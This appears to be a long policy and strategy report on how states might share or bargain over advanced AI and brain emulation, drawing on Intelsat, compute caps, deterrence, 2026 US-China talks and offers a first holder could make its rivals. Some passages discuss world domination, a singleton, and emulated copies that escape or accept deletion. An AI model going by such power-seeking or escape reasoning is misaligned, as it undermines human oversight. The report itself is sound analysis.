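If a coalition copied Intelsat's early terms, the leading country would hold a majority of the votes. Its partners would contribute money and agree not to build competing systems, in return for part ownership and some say in decisions. The leader would need its partners for more than money, because the Netherlands makes the machines that print the most advanced chips and Taiwan makes most of those chips. The American government needed partners for its satellites in much the same way.

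A minority vote might be worth much less in an AI project than it was in Intelsat. An Intelsat member that lost a vote paid a bit more for a satellite or saw the contract go to an American company. A partner that lost a vote on how to use the world's most capable AI could end up depending on a system it had paid for but could not control.

Partners in a shared AI project might not be able to improve their terms later the way Intelsat's members did in the permanent agreement of 1971, when the United States still needed their telephone traffic. If the AI project became able to design chips and run factories, the leader would need its partners less each year, and a promise to renegotiate would be harder to believe. Partners would do better to insist on strong voting rights before they handed over anything, whereas Intelsat's members gained theirs afterward.

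"Chips for Peace", which Cullen O'Keefe proposed in 2024 and Hatz summarizes, would create a looser club of countries modelled on Atoms for Peace. Members would regulate their own advanced AI, share its benefits widely, and limit non-members' access to chips and other essentials. Hatz notes the objection that a club of advanced countries could deepen the divide between members and everyone else, which critics also raise against the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A coalition would also leave the rivalry with China unchanged unless China joined on terms that gave it real power.

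### Limits checked through chips and data centers

Training an advanced AI system takes enormous computing power, so several proposals would treat computing power the way nuclear weapons treaties treat uranium and plutonium. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil proposed a worldwide cap on computing power in 2023. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes its scheme as a "pause button" and cites the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention as its strongest precedents. Both treaties combine legal duties with inspection.

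A cap on training compute works by making a violation large or slow. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forbidden training run takes 100,000 chips for three months. Inspectors would have a good chance of noticing a site that size. A hidden site with 5,000 chips would need five years. But if better methods halve the computing needed every year, a cheat who waits two years needs a quarter as much and can finish in 15 months. The treaty would therefore have to lower the cap regularly, and each reduction would restrict more ordinary work.

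The chemical and biological weapons treaties show how much arms control depends on inspection. Wasil and colleagues report that inspectors under the chemical convention can visit any member state and oversee the destruction of stockpiles. Under the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no formal inspections, the Soviet Union ran a secret program that defectors eventually exposed. The United States rejected one proposed method of verifying that convention because it might reveal proprietary information. The United States demanded international inspection in 1946, but it might be among the countries most reluctant to accept inspection of AI, because American AI companies would have similar secrets to protect.

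A cap gives rivals a reason to sign that a simple halt, such as the one Stimson suggested in 1945, does not. Suppose the leader has trained a system using 100 units of computing and its rival has reached 40. A halt would preserve that gap, while a cap of 100 would let the rival catch up in scale while the leader stayed at 100, though the leader might still have better methods.

The rival could reach the cap only if it had enough chips, but American policy is moving toward restricting them. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that Trump said on 20 November he wanted to sell China only older chips and would accept selling none, although he conceded that China would then make its own. New American rules also restrict Chinese organizations from renting advanced processors in data centers abroad, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to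 keep humans in charge of military AI*. Export controls and an international cap would both depend on there being few chip suppliers. If the controls push China to build its own supply, a later treaty will be harder to check, much as newly discovered uranium deposits would have made the Authority's work harder.

### Would rivals think the terms were fair?

The strongest objection from 1946 applies to all three kinds of proposal. In a 2025 study for RAND, an American research organization, Benjamin Boudreaux and his co-authors concluded that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan because it saw the plan as an attempt to cement American nuclear dominance. They expect rivals to take the same view of any AI plan that locks in one country's lead, Hatz reports. Cui Fan, a Chinese professor of trade, has already described American policy this way. He said in November that Washington seemed to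 want the two countries to manage risks jointly while it kept its technological advantage, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). Global Times is a state newspaper, so Beijing is at least willing to see this view in print.

The RAND study probably overstates the role of unfairness in the Soviet refusal, since Stalin was already building a bomb and might have rejected fair terms too. Most countries later accepted unequal terms in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but Boudreaux argues that the treaty became possible only once the two superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. He doubts that the main AI powers will reach a broad agreement until they share an idea of what a stable balance in AI would look like.

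Wasil and colleagues suggest sharing the benefits of AI to encourage countries to join, as the chemical and nuclear agencies do with their technologies. This might attract countries without advanced AI, but it is less likely to satisfy a close rival, which wants to be able to build the systems as well as use them.

Giving a rival that ability could create another danger. Stafford and colleagues, whose 2022 model Hatz describes, found that races between closely matched competitors are particularly dangerous, and that investment in safety can increase risk by encouraging developers to release immature systems sooner. A leader that closed the gap to make its offer look fair might therefore intensify the race, unless limits on both sides took effect at the same time. The old dispute over stages would then be harder to settle, because the two sides would have to agree on a transfer and a limit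 together.

### Deterrence instead of sharing

In 2025, Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors took a different lesson from the nuclear age. Their "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" adapts the Cold War idea that neither side attacks because both would be destroyed. Each country's data centers would be vulnerable to attack, and a country that tried to gain dominance through superintelligence could expect its rivals to sabotage the project. They also propose measures to keep dangerous AI from rogue actors and make the United States more competitive.

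Nobody has to hand over technology or trust a promise under this scheme, so the problem of who goes first disappears. But rivals still have to know when a project is getting close and be able to damage it. Deterrence would depend on rivals knowing the locations and weak points of data centers, which an inspection treaty would have to keep from leaking.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rival would lose 100 if the leader's project succeeded. The rival puts the chance of success at one half, so its expected loss is 50. Sabotage that works four times in five would reduce that loss by 40. If the rival would lose 30 to the leader's retaliation, sabotage is worth the risk, and the leader has reason not to start. If the leader spreads its work across hidden sites and sabotage works only two times in five, it reduces the expected loss by 20, which is less than the 30 lost to retaliation, so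 the rival holds back and the leader can go ahead.

A leader thus has strong reason to hide and protect its data centers, which would weaken the scheme. So would a 2022 proposal by Baum and colleagues, who suggested that rival AI powers could coexist fairly peacefully if each threatened to retaliate for attacks on its essential AI infrastructure. In the example, raising the cost of retaliation from 30 to 50 would stop the sabotage even when it was likely to work. Both proposals borrow from nuclear deterrence, but the first depends on a real threat of attacks on AI projects, while the second uses the threat of retaliation to prevent them.

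### Where official talks stand in December 2026

At a summit in Washington in September 2026, Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed on a dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI and a direct channel for reporting incidents. The White House said the next exchange would take place "by November 2026", and the Chinese government said "in November 2026", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Neither government's text mentioned limits on development or shared control.

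On 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two countries to use the dialogue to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and keeping people in control of them, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Even this exchange may be limited. Jeffrey Ding's study of American nuclear safety cooperation with Russia and China, which Hatz summarizes, found that sharing the more complex safety technologies required a high degree of trust, because each side risked exposing sensitive information.

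Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. They announced no major breakthrough, although the Chinese account included a promise of more cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Bessent had presented the summit as a way to advance the dialogue, but reports from Shenzhen describe no separate session, so it is unclear whether the leaders' meeting was the promised exchange.

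The next day Trump said that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, without saying what they would cover or when talks on them would begin. This was a change from September, when he had been reluctant to add any. Bessent said the same day that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this agreement, and TechRadar found that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor it. The understanding resembles Gromyko's first proposal in that each country would check itself, but it would require much less, because neither side would have to give up a weapon.

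Britain wants to go further. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, at a summit in Miami in December. He hopes the group will agree on an AI "pact" in Manchester in November 2027. enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek summary of a Politico report, lists his four principles:

- human control of AI
- openness about new discoveries in AI laboratories
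- independent checks on how developers manage risk
- making the most of the technology's benefits

Some in the British government envision technical standards that the companies could largely supervise themselves, followed by a formal global agreement. According to the report, the United States, China or both would probably resist such an agreement. Burnham has told Parliament that waiting until November 2027 to agree on safeguards would be too late, but the organizers in Miami have planned no separate session on AI.

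## What would the first holder of brain emulation have that its rivals lacked?

The first holder of brain emulation would have skilled workers it could copy like files, while its rivals would still need decades to raise and train people. With enough computers, it could run the copies faster than a living person thinks, and it could restart them from a saved state in which they were rested and loyal. Writers who take emulation seriously disagree about whether this would let the holder dominate the world. The lead would be easier to steal than the American lead in atomic weapons, because a rival with the file would need neither a mine nor an enrichment plant. Nobody is close to having such a lead, and in 2026 researchers still cannot emulate a fruit fly.

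### How a brain would become a program

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), which followed a 2007 workshop in Oxford, described three steps for emulating a brain. A laboratory would preserve the brain, cut it into very thin slices and image them under microscopes. Software would then trace every neuron through the images, find the connections between neurons (synapses), and estimate how each one behaves. Finally, a computer would run the resulting model, linked to a simulated body and surroundings. The scan would destroy the brain, because imaging a living brain in such detail looks much harder.

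An emulation has to reproduce the brain's inner workings as well as its behaviour. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary left out, it would probably make one up. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it had none.

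The engineers would need to know only how each small part of a brain responds to its neighbours, not how the brain produces intelligence. This works only if details below a certain size make no important difference to behaviour, a condition Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation. Most of the workshop's participants expected that a model of individual neurons, perhaps including their electrical and chemical states, would be detailed enough. If thinking depended on the exact position of single molecules, no practical computer could run the model.

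Sandberg and Bostrom also distinguish several levels of success. A generic emulation would behave and learn like a human but would not replicate any particular person. An individual emulation would keep most of one person's memories and skills. The economic claims about emulation assume that an emulation can at least do a normal job.

### What researchers can do now

The largest nervous systems anyone has mapped completely belong to fruit flies. A map of a male fly's nervous system, released in 2026, contains about 166,700 neurons (Popular AI, 2026, *Fruit fly brain AI is real*). A human brain has about 86 billion, roughly half a million times as many.

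The largest detailed reconstruction in mice is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex with about 120,000 neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues report that in a similar piece of human brain, people have fully checked the computer's tracing of only 104 cells out of about 16,000. They estimate that reconstructing one neuron cost about $16,500 for the first worm map, published in 1986, and about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish.

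A map also leaves out much of how neurons behave, which scientists learn by recording living brains. No one has recorded more than 90% of the neurons in any animal at once. In the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, the best recordings cover about half. Researchers can spend years mapping a dead brain, but they have to record a living one without damaging it, and Zanichelli and colleagues expect recordings of whole mammal brains to stay out of reach for the foreseeable future. A human emulation would therefore require working out what neurons do from their structure, which nobody knows how to do reliably.

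The best fly models reproduce a few behaviours. One from 2024 used the wiring of about 140,000 neurons. When researchers simulated the taste of sugar, the model's activity roughly matched recordings from feeding flies. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), points out that most of the model's neurons stayed silent and that it did not fly, learn or court.

In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems said it had connected a version of this model to a virtual body, and it plans to emulate a mouse within two years, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. That autumn, hobbyists posted videos of the male fly's brain playing video games. The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault examined the ones whose code he could find, and reports in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026) that most of these did not show a full loop from sensing to movement, and that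 one fly had learned a single track of a rhythm game and could not play others.

Chinese researchers have simulated 86 billion neurons on a supercomputer with 14,000 graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that also run AI systems. They guessed the wiring from a brain scan about a million times too coarse to show single cells, and gave each neuron a tenth to a fifth as many synapses as a real one has. The simulation ran at 1/120 of normal speed, so an emulated person at that speed would need 40 days to work an eight-hour shift.

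Schons guesses that a first human emulation might cost tens of billions of dollars and arrive by the late 2040s. He warns that the cost could easily be ten times higher and the date 20 to 50 years later. When he scales up mouse costs, he gets about $100 billion for the first human wiring map alone, so a total in the tens of billions makes sense only if equipment becomes much cheaper. An older forecast, Sandberg's *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (2014), gave a significant chance of success before 2064 if emulation is feasible at all.

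Schons also expects the first emulations to be generic, because researchers will have to combine data from many brains. So the first holder might not be able to copy its best physicist. It would have something closer to an average mind that it still had to educate. But it would have to educate that mind only once, and could then copy the trained version.

### One worker, many copies

The American lead in 1946 rested partly on experienced engineers, each of whom could teach only a limited number of students over several years. The first holder of brain emulation could copy one such engineer and have a thousand equally experienced ones as soon as it had the computers to run them.

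Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, describes another gain from saved states, which are stored snapshots of an emulation from which the holder can start identical copies. People work best for only part of the day, so the holder could save a worker at their most alert, start a copy for each short task and delete it afterwards. If a person has one excellent hour a day, 24 copies run one after another would give 24 excellent hours. Shulman thinks this might raise productivity severalfold for tasks that take less than about an hour. It helps less with long projects, because each new copy lacks what the previous one learned.

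The holder could also test ways of teaching on thousands of copies and keep the best students as the starting point for the next round. It could test copies' loyalty in staged situations, then fill an army, a police force and a civil service with copies of the most reliable one. It could replace each copy after a short time to keep its opinions from drifting. These methods all require deleting vast numbers of people, or at least of programs that think and act like people. Shulman expects emulations that care about their own survival to try to escape, so he thinks the gains would go to groups whose members accept deletion.

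How much the holder could do with its copies at first would depend on the price of computing. Schons estimates that emulating a human brain with the simplest model neurons would take about 20,000 GPUs. At a hypothetical price of $20,000 each, the hardware for one emulated engineer would cost $400 million, and almost any employer would be better off hiring a living one. If the price fell a thousandfold, the hardware would cost $400,000, and a government could run 10,000 copies for $4 billion.

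The first holder's lead depends on what delays emulation longest. If researchers are waiting for better computers, the first emulations will be slow and expensive, and rivals will have time to react. If they are waiting for brain data, cheap computers may already exist when the data arrive, and the holder could start thousands of copies within weeks. Schons thinks data are the main obstacle today, which suggests a sudden lead. In Sandberg's 2014 model, the later emulation arrives, the more likely computing is to be a difficulty.

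Speed has similar limits. Running an emulation ten times as fast takes at least ten times the computing power, and the chips must also exchange data ten times as fast. Data exchange is already the main thing that slows large simulations. A team that managed this speedup could do four years of thinking, the length of the American atomic monopoly, in about five months, but running its experiments and building the factories it designed would take as long as ever.

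### How fast could an economy of copies grow?

Shulman reports the economist Robin Hanson's claim that emulations could make economies double in size every few weeks or less. Today an economy can build machines quickly but cannot produce skilled workers quickly, so it eventually has too few people to run the machines. If a computer can be a worker, the economy can build both workers and machines quickly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a computer running an emulation costs $20,000 and the emulation's work is worth $10,000 a week. That work pays for a second computer in two weeks, so the number of workers doubles every two weeks.

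The claim assumes that emulations can do almost any job more cheaply than people, that only the supply of computers limits their number, and that factories can make computers as fast as buyers can pay for them. Shulman expects competition to push wages down towards the cost of running an emulation, which would leave most human wages below what a person needs to live on. In the example, if the value of an emulation's work fell to $400 a week, the emulation would take nearly a year to pay for the next computer.

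Chip factories take years to build and depend on mines, power stations and suppliers in many countries. Emulated engineers might speed up some of this work, but nobody has shown that a whole industrial economy could double in weeks. That claim is best read as a simple model's prediction of what would happen if every physical obstacle were overcome.

The growth rate matters for the balance of power because it determines how much a head start is worth. If two countries start level and one begins growing *L* weeks before the other, its economy will be ahead by a factor of

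2^(L/D)

where *D* is the number of weeks it takes to double. With a doubling every two weeks, a head start of six months makes the leader about 8,000 times as large as its rival. With a doubling every year, the same head start makes it only about 1.4 times as large. A company with a thousandth of the world's output would need ten doublings to match everyone else if they stood still, which would take 20 weeks at the fast rate and ten years at the slow one.

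### Decisive strategic advantage and the atomic example

Such a lead might bring what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a singleton. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2005) defines this as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy. It could be a dictatorship, a democratic world republic or a machine. The Atomic Development Authority would not have been a singleton, since its designers assumed that a country could throw out the Authority's staff and seize its plants.

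Bostrom thinks a singleton could avoid arms races and other problems that separate states cannot solve. But a bad singleton would have no neighbours to overtake it, invade it or take in its refugees. He thinks it more likely than not that humanity's descendants will eventually form one, perhaps because someone uses a technological lead to keep everyone else from catching up.

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom calls a lead big enough for complete world domination a decisive strategic advantage. His main historical example is the American atomic monopoly of 1945 to 1949. He argues that the United States may have had such an advantage in those years, or could have gained one by building bombs as fast as possible. It could then have threatened or attacked any country that tried to build its own bombs. It could also have used its position to bargain for a strong international government,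 and he treats the Baruch Plan as an attempt at this. Bostrom suggests that governments pass up such chances partly because they fear the risk, since few leaders would accept an even chance of ruling the world or ruining their own country.

The American atomic monopoly shows that a monopoly need not give its holder a decisive advantage. In the first years of the monopoly the American arsenal was tiny, and the Soviet Union had kept fighting after losing far more territory and industry to the German invasion than so few bombs could have destroyed. To gain a decisive advantage, the United States would probably have had to turn its factories over to making bombs for several years, and it had not done so when the monopoly ended.

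The holder of emulation might not have to make this choice, because the copies that ran its economy in peacetime would also be building up its lead. Shulman argues that emulation could weaken the fear of retaliation that restrained governments in the past. He imagines a country that can destroy its enemy in a surprise attack but would lose 90% of its own inhabitants to retaliation. People who value their own lives would refuse to attack, but copies that accept deletion as part of daily life might not, since the survivors could replace the dead once they had rebuilt the computers. The country's humans could not be replaced, so the argument applies fully only where emulations make the decisions.

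### Would one group end up in charge?

Shulman calls a group of related emulations whose members will sacrifice themselves for shared aims a "superorganism". He expects such groups to win in an open market because they can delete and replace members freely, and could sell their labour without fearing that copies would run off and undercut them. A country that banned superorganisms might fall behind one that allowed them, and rapid growth could give a single nation most of the world's economic and military power. Several superorganisms could also merge peacefully into a singleton, with joint teams of copies checking that each group kept its promises.

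Hanson replied in a blog post, *Shulman On Superorgs*. He does not dispute that emulation would be important, but thinks Shulman overrates the value of shared aims. Evolution and human institutions have produced strong loyalty in bodies, families and small teams, but much weaker loyalty in nations. Keeping millions of minds in agreement would take a lot of resources when each has to adapt to its own work. If the holder avoids this by running only short-lived copies of one person, it loses what the copies learn, because there may be no easy way to merge their experience. The copied person may also be fairly good at everything but worse at each job than a specialist.

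Hanson also thinks ordinary contracts could achieve most of what Shulman wants. Before the holder made a copy, the original could agree to terms such as ending the copy's life when it could no longer pay for its computer. Emulations would need property rights anyway, if only to stop other groups from stealing or enslaving them. He concludes that organizations might grow somewhat larger, but sees no reason for them to cover the whole world.

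Hanson makes the stronger case about how emulations would organize themselves once many people had them, but he says less about the period when only one country did. To dominate, that country would need fast growth and a long enough lead, but not identical citizens. Hanson himself estimates that growth could be very fast. If economies doubled in weeks and rivals took a year to catch up, one group could win even if Hanson were right about contracts. If doubling took years, or rivals caught up within weeks, Shulman's superorganisms would probably have to share the world.

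### The two monopolies compared

| | American atomic monopoly, 1945–49 | First holder of brain emulation |
|---|---|---|
| **Scarce inputs** | Uranium ore, huge plants, experienced engineers | Brain data and neuroscience until the first success; then only the file and enough chips |
| **Visibility of facilities** | Plants hard to disguise; tests detectable from abroad | Data centers and brain laboratories look much like ordinary ones; no test to detect |
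| **How the secret could leak** | Spies and published reports; the rival still had to find ore and build plants | Published research, or theft of a working copy |
| **Usefulness in peace** | Little for the bomb itself; reactors came later | Almost any work that a person can do at a computer |
| **Likely length of the lead** | Four years | Unknown; perhaps years if rivals repeat the research, or weeks if they steal the file |

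Even with the help of spies, Stalin's engineers needed until 1949 to make a bomb, whereas someone who stole a working emulation would have a finished product. Schons estimates that a human brain model would occupy one to three petabytes of memory. Sending one petabyte over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection takes about nine days, which a careful holder might notice, but a thief with access to the building could carry it out on fifty large hard disks.

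The thief would still need chips, and with only a few could run only a few copies, so chips would take over some of the role that uranium played in 1946. The stolen person might also refuse to work for the thief, but that would be a weak defence, because the thief could keep restarting the same saved state and try a new threat or argument each time.

Brain research is still mostly open, whereas nuclear physicists stopped publishing during the war. Zanichelli and colleagues publish the data behind their report, and anyone can download the male fly map. They estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation. A government that recruited a few dozen of them could learn most of what the researchers at a leading project knew, and another government might notice that the recruits had stopped publishing.

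Peaceful uses also make the lead harder to guard. Truman could benefit from his bombs while keeping them in a few guarded stores, but a holder of emulation gains most by running copies in many companies and data centers, and someone could steal a copy from any of them. The holder could instead keep the files in one building and sell the emulations' work over a network, but then customers abroad would know which building their economies depended on.

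### If advanced AI comes first

In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom mentioned the risk that artificial intelligence would overtake emulation, and noted that partial results from brain research would be useful in AI. A laboratory that learned how one part of the brain recognizes patterns could use the method in an AI system long before it could emulate a person, so work on emulation might help AI arrive first.

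AI is also speeding up brain research. Schons writes that a Google program, PATHFINDER, has cut the human labour of checking traced neurons about 80-fold. He doubts that AI will shorten the whole project by as much, because better software cannot remove the time it takes to prepare tissue, image it and record live animals.

Capable AI would shrink the first holder's advantage, because AI systems are also programs that their owners can copy and run at high speed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the holder's human workforce does 1 unit of skilled work and its emulations do 9. Without AI, emulations increase its skilled labour tenfold. If every major power already has AI systems that do 100 units, the same emulations raise the holder's total from 101 to 110, or about 9%. Any decisive advantage would then more likely belong to whoever led in AI.

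The first holder would then still have copies of particular people, whose memories and loyalties others could know and judge. This might matter more for making agreements than for winning a race, but only if the technology could reproduce an individual. Schons forecasts that the first emulations will not do so.

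## What could that holder offer its rivals?

The first holder of brain emulation could offer its rivals the goods its emulations make, a share of its income or computers, votes in a joint body, places for their people on its machines, machines on their soil, the technology itself, or a promise not to attack. It could go back on most of these offers whenever it liked, so they would do little to reassure a country that feared domination. Handing over the technology would be final, but it would end the monopoly. Countries would probably find it easiest to make a deal before anyone had succeeded, while any of them might still be the one left behind.

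The rival would want a share of the gains and some assurance that the holder would not use its lead to dominate it. The holder would want the rival not to steal the file, sabotage the holder's data centers, attack, or race to catch up. The offers made between 1946 and 1987 suggest four questions about anything the holder proposes. What is it worth to the rival? Can the holder withdraw it later? Can the rival check that it arrived intact? Does giving it end the monopoly? The answers below are untested inferences from those cases and from how emulation would work.

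### Goods, income and votes

The holder could most easily share what its emulations produce, such as medicines, engineering designs, software and research. Emulated engineers could also work for a rival's ministry over a network. The holder could stop this service, much as a supplier can stop shipping reactor fuel, but it could not take back a vaccine formula it had already delivered. The rival could test a vaccine before using it, but software and complicated machines would be harder to check because the holder could hide a flaw that only it knew how to exploit. A rival that depended on the service might also let its own engineering and manufacturing decline, which would leave it weaker when the service stopped than if it had never accepted the offer.

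An offer of income would have to be a percentage, because a fixed sum would soon be tiny relative to the holder's output. If that output started at 100 and doubled ten times, it would reach 102,400. A fixed payment of 10 would fall from a tenth of output to about 0.01%, while a 10% share would grow to 10,240. The rival would have trouble checking that it received its full share, since the holder would keep the accounts. Emulations designing weapons for their own government would sell nothing, so their work might never appear as income.

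Computing power would be easier to check because the rival could count and test the chips that arrived. The holder could stop future deliveries but could not recall chips already on the rival's territory. The rival could not use the chips to run emulations without the file, but it could use them to run AI systems, and having them would let it catch up faster if it ever obtained the file.

Other members' votes in Intelsat mattered because the United States needed their telephone traffic. A similar joint body for emulation could let rivals help decide what the emulations work on and who benefits. A rival could see that its votes counted in meetings, but would find it much harder to check whether the machines followed the decisions. One copy of an emulation file in an undeclared building would be enough for a second project outside the body's control. If the body's data centers were all in the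 holder's country, the holder could also expel the other members' staff.

### The rival's own people on the holder's machines

The holder could scan a few people whom the rival had chosen and run their emulations as the rival's staff. The rival would get workers whose judgement and loyalties it already knew, instead of copies of the holder's citizens. This would require emulations of particular individuals, which may come later than generic ones. Since scanning would destroy the brain, the volunteers might have to be people who are already dying.

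The holder would control the machines, so it could pause these emulations, slow them down or delete them. It could also copy them in secret and use the staged tests that Shulman describes to learn what secrets the rival's officials knew and which threats and arguments worked on them. A cautious rival would therefore send people who knew little, but they would be less useful as representatives. A head of government who volunteered would expose everything he knew.

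The rival could question its emulated citizens about their childhoods to check that the scan had preserved their memories. It would have much more trouble finding out whether the holder had later altered those citizens, because the altered people would be the ones answering. The rival would also see only the copies that the holder chose to connect.

### Machines on the rival's territory

A rival that feared being cut off might ask for computers in its own country, already loaded with working emulations. The consultants of 1946 proposed something similar, a strategic balance of plants.

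The holder would have to decide whether the machines needed a regular signal from home to keep running. If they did, the holder could switch them off, and the rival would be little better off than with a service over a network. If they did not, the rival would have working emulations on its soil and unlimited time to open the machines and copy the contents. The holder would have to assume that the rival's engineers would eventually succeed, so placing sealed machines abroad would slowly hand over the technology. That might suit a holder that expected its lead to last two years anyway and expected the seals to hold for about as long.

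The emulations inside would still be the holder's people, loyal to it, and they would be in the rival's country. A careful rival would keep them away from its power grid, banks and army, which would make the gift less valuable.

### The technology itself, or only a promise

A full transfer would include the file, the scanning methods and enough chips to use them. The rival could check the file by running it, but the holder could have selected and educated the emulations to favour the holder, and the rival might put a million copies into its offices before noticing. The rival would be safer taking the equipment and instructions and scanning its own citizens, though it would then take longer to discover a missing step.

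Sharing the technology could also endanger everyone. Shulman argues that when groups of emulations compete closely, each is under pressure to alter its members' minds to raise output, even at some risk of insanity or changed values. More holders would mean more of this competition. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2018) raises a related worry that AI far more capable than people might lead to the discovery of a cheap weapon that could destroy humanity. Stopping the weapon's spread might take a singleton or intense worldwide surveillance. A holder could use this argument to justify keeping its monopoly, but a rival would have good reason to distrust it, since a government seeking to dominate the world would make the same argument.

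A promise not to use emulation for attack would be worth little, because the holder would give up nothing by making it and could break it in a moment, and the rival might learn of this only when the attack began. The holder could make its promise more believable by giving up something visible, such as defenses against the rival's nuclear missiles, which the United States and the Soviet Union largely agreed not to build in 1972. The rival could then still retaliate, and it could use satellites to watch for interceptor tests, though it might miss a new kind of defense that emulated engineers had invented.

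| Offer | Worth to the rival | Can the holder withdraw it? | Can the rival check it? | Does it end the monopoly? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Products of emulated labor** | High in peacetime, with little protection | Future supply yes, delivered goods no | Medicines yes, software only partly | No |
| **Share of income** | High if it is a percentage | Yes | Poorly, since the holder keeps the accounts | No |
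| **Share of computing power** | Moderate without the file, high with it | Future deliveries only | Yes | No, but it shortens the lead if the file leaks |
| **Seats and votes** | Depends on how much the holder needs its partners | In practice yes, by ignoring the body or expelling its staff | Votes yes, obedience no | No |
| **Rival's people on the holder's machines** | Trusted workers, at the price of exposed secrets | Yes | Memories yes, tampering and secret copies no | No |
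| **Machines on the rival's territory** | High, because they could survive a break in relations | Only if they need a signal from the holder | Output yes, loyalties no | Probably, once the rival opens them |
| **Full technology** | Highest | No | Mostly, by using it | Yes |
| **Promise not to attack** | Low by itself | Yes, at any moment | Only once the holder breaks it | No |

### The dilemma

Any offer the holder could withdraw would protect the rival least when the rival most needed protection. After a few years of rapid growth, the holder might no longer need the rival's goodwill and could stop honoring the offer with little harm to itself. This is the commitment problem again, and even a sincere holder would face it. Apart from goods and chips already delivered, any offer the holder could not withdraw would give away its lead.

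In an invented example, the holder offers a rival services worth 10 a year to give up its own emulation project, which is worth 40 to the rival. If the holder kept its word for ten years, the rival would receive 100. If the holder stopped after one year, the rival would have 10 and no project. The rival should therefore accept if it sees at least a one-in-three chance that the holder will keep its word. But a holder that stopped providing the services might also use its lead to dominate the rival. If the rival counts that as a further loss of 60, it should accept only if the chance is at least three in five.

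The holder could make up for some of this distrust with more generous terms. Doubling the services to 20 a year would bring the required chance back down to one in three. This works only if money can offset the loss from being dominated. A government that expected to be overthrown or destroyed would put that loss far higher than 60, and no realistic payment would persuade it.

The holder might do better to ask for a concession that the rival could also take back. A rival that paused its project but kept its laboratories and staff together could restart if the payments stopped. Each side could then punish the other for cheating. The bargain would hold as long as restarting was a serious threat, but that would not be long if the holder's economy doubled every few weeks.

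### A transfer that cannot be cut into parts

A staged exchange would not work here, because even most of an emulation file is of little use without the rest. Once the file is complete, the rival can run as many copies as its computers allow. The holder would keep its monopoly until the last instalment, so a rival that gave something in return for each one would face the same problem as a country bargaining over the last atomic bomb.

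Computers allow a kind of exchange that was unavailable in 1946. The two sides could send each other encrypted files, check that they had arrived, and swap the keys at the same moment. This might work if the rival were offering data in return, such as a list of its laboratories. But the holder would mostly want the rival not to attack it or misuse the technology for years afterwards, and the rival could not deliver that all at once. Once the rival had the key, the holder would have little left to withhold.

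Chips might be the best way to restore a staged transfer. If the holder controlled the supply, it could hand over the file first and then send chips in instalments. Schons estimates that one emulated person would need about 20,000 GPUs, so a rival with 200,000 could run only ten people. If the holder could run 10,000 emulated people, it would still be far ahead after giving up the secret, and each shipment would reduce its lead a little. But this fails if the rival can buy or make its own chips. The holder would also take a permanent risk at the start, since it could never get the file back.

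The two sides would still have to agree on the size of each instalment. Zaidi and Dafoe note that balanced stages are harder to design when governments disagree about how strong they are and how much they give up at each stage. The two sides could easily disagree about both if nobody had yet used the technology in a war or a large economy.

The holder could also deposit an encrypted copy of the file in the rival's country and divide the key among several neutral governments. They would release the key if the holder broke the agreement, so the holder would keep its monopoly only while it complied. The fuel bank in Kazakhstan is a similar backup. Neutral experts would have to run the copy before encrypting it, to make sure the file worked. Those experts could leak it, and the neutral governments could combine their parts of the key and use the file themselves. The governments would also have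 to decide quickly whether the holder had cheated. If they argued for six months while the holder's economy doubled every two weeks, the file would arrive too late to help the rival much.

### Short leads and large gains

A holder has less reason to protect its monopoly if it expects rivals to catch up before its own economy has doubled many times. A short lead also strengthens a rival's position, because the rival can refuse a poor offer and wait. Both governments might then prefer a deal, but the holder would have to offer more to get one.

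The holder would also have to believe its lead would not last long. Confident governments can find reasons to think otherwise. Zaidi and Dafoe note that some Americans, including the diplomat George Kennan, thought diplomacy, conflict or even a Soviet collapse might slow or stop the Soviet bomb project.

Large economic gains would let the holder give its rivals a lot at little cost to itself. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that if the world economy grew 50 to 75 times, 5% of it would give everyone a basic income of $40,000 a year. That growth is about six doublings. Hanson has also given a slower range for an economy of emulations, doubling every month to every year, and at those rates six doublings would take between six months and six years. Bostrom and colleagues think that at such levels of wealth it might not matter much whether a very rich state gave away 0.1%, 1% or 10% of its output,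 as long as it gave something.

Their argument relies on each extra dollar mattering less to someone who already has many. They think the same is roughly true of power for most people, who would rather be sure of running their own lives than take a 10% chance of running ten people's lives and a 90% chance of running none. Governments may not feel this way about each other, because a country that is twice as rich as before can still be conquered by one that is a thousand times as rich.

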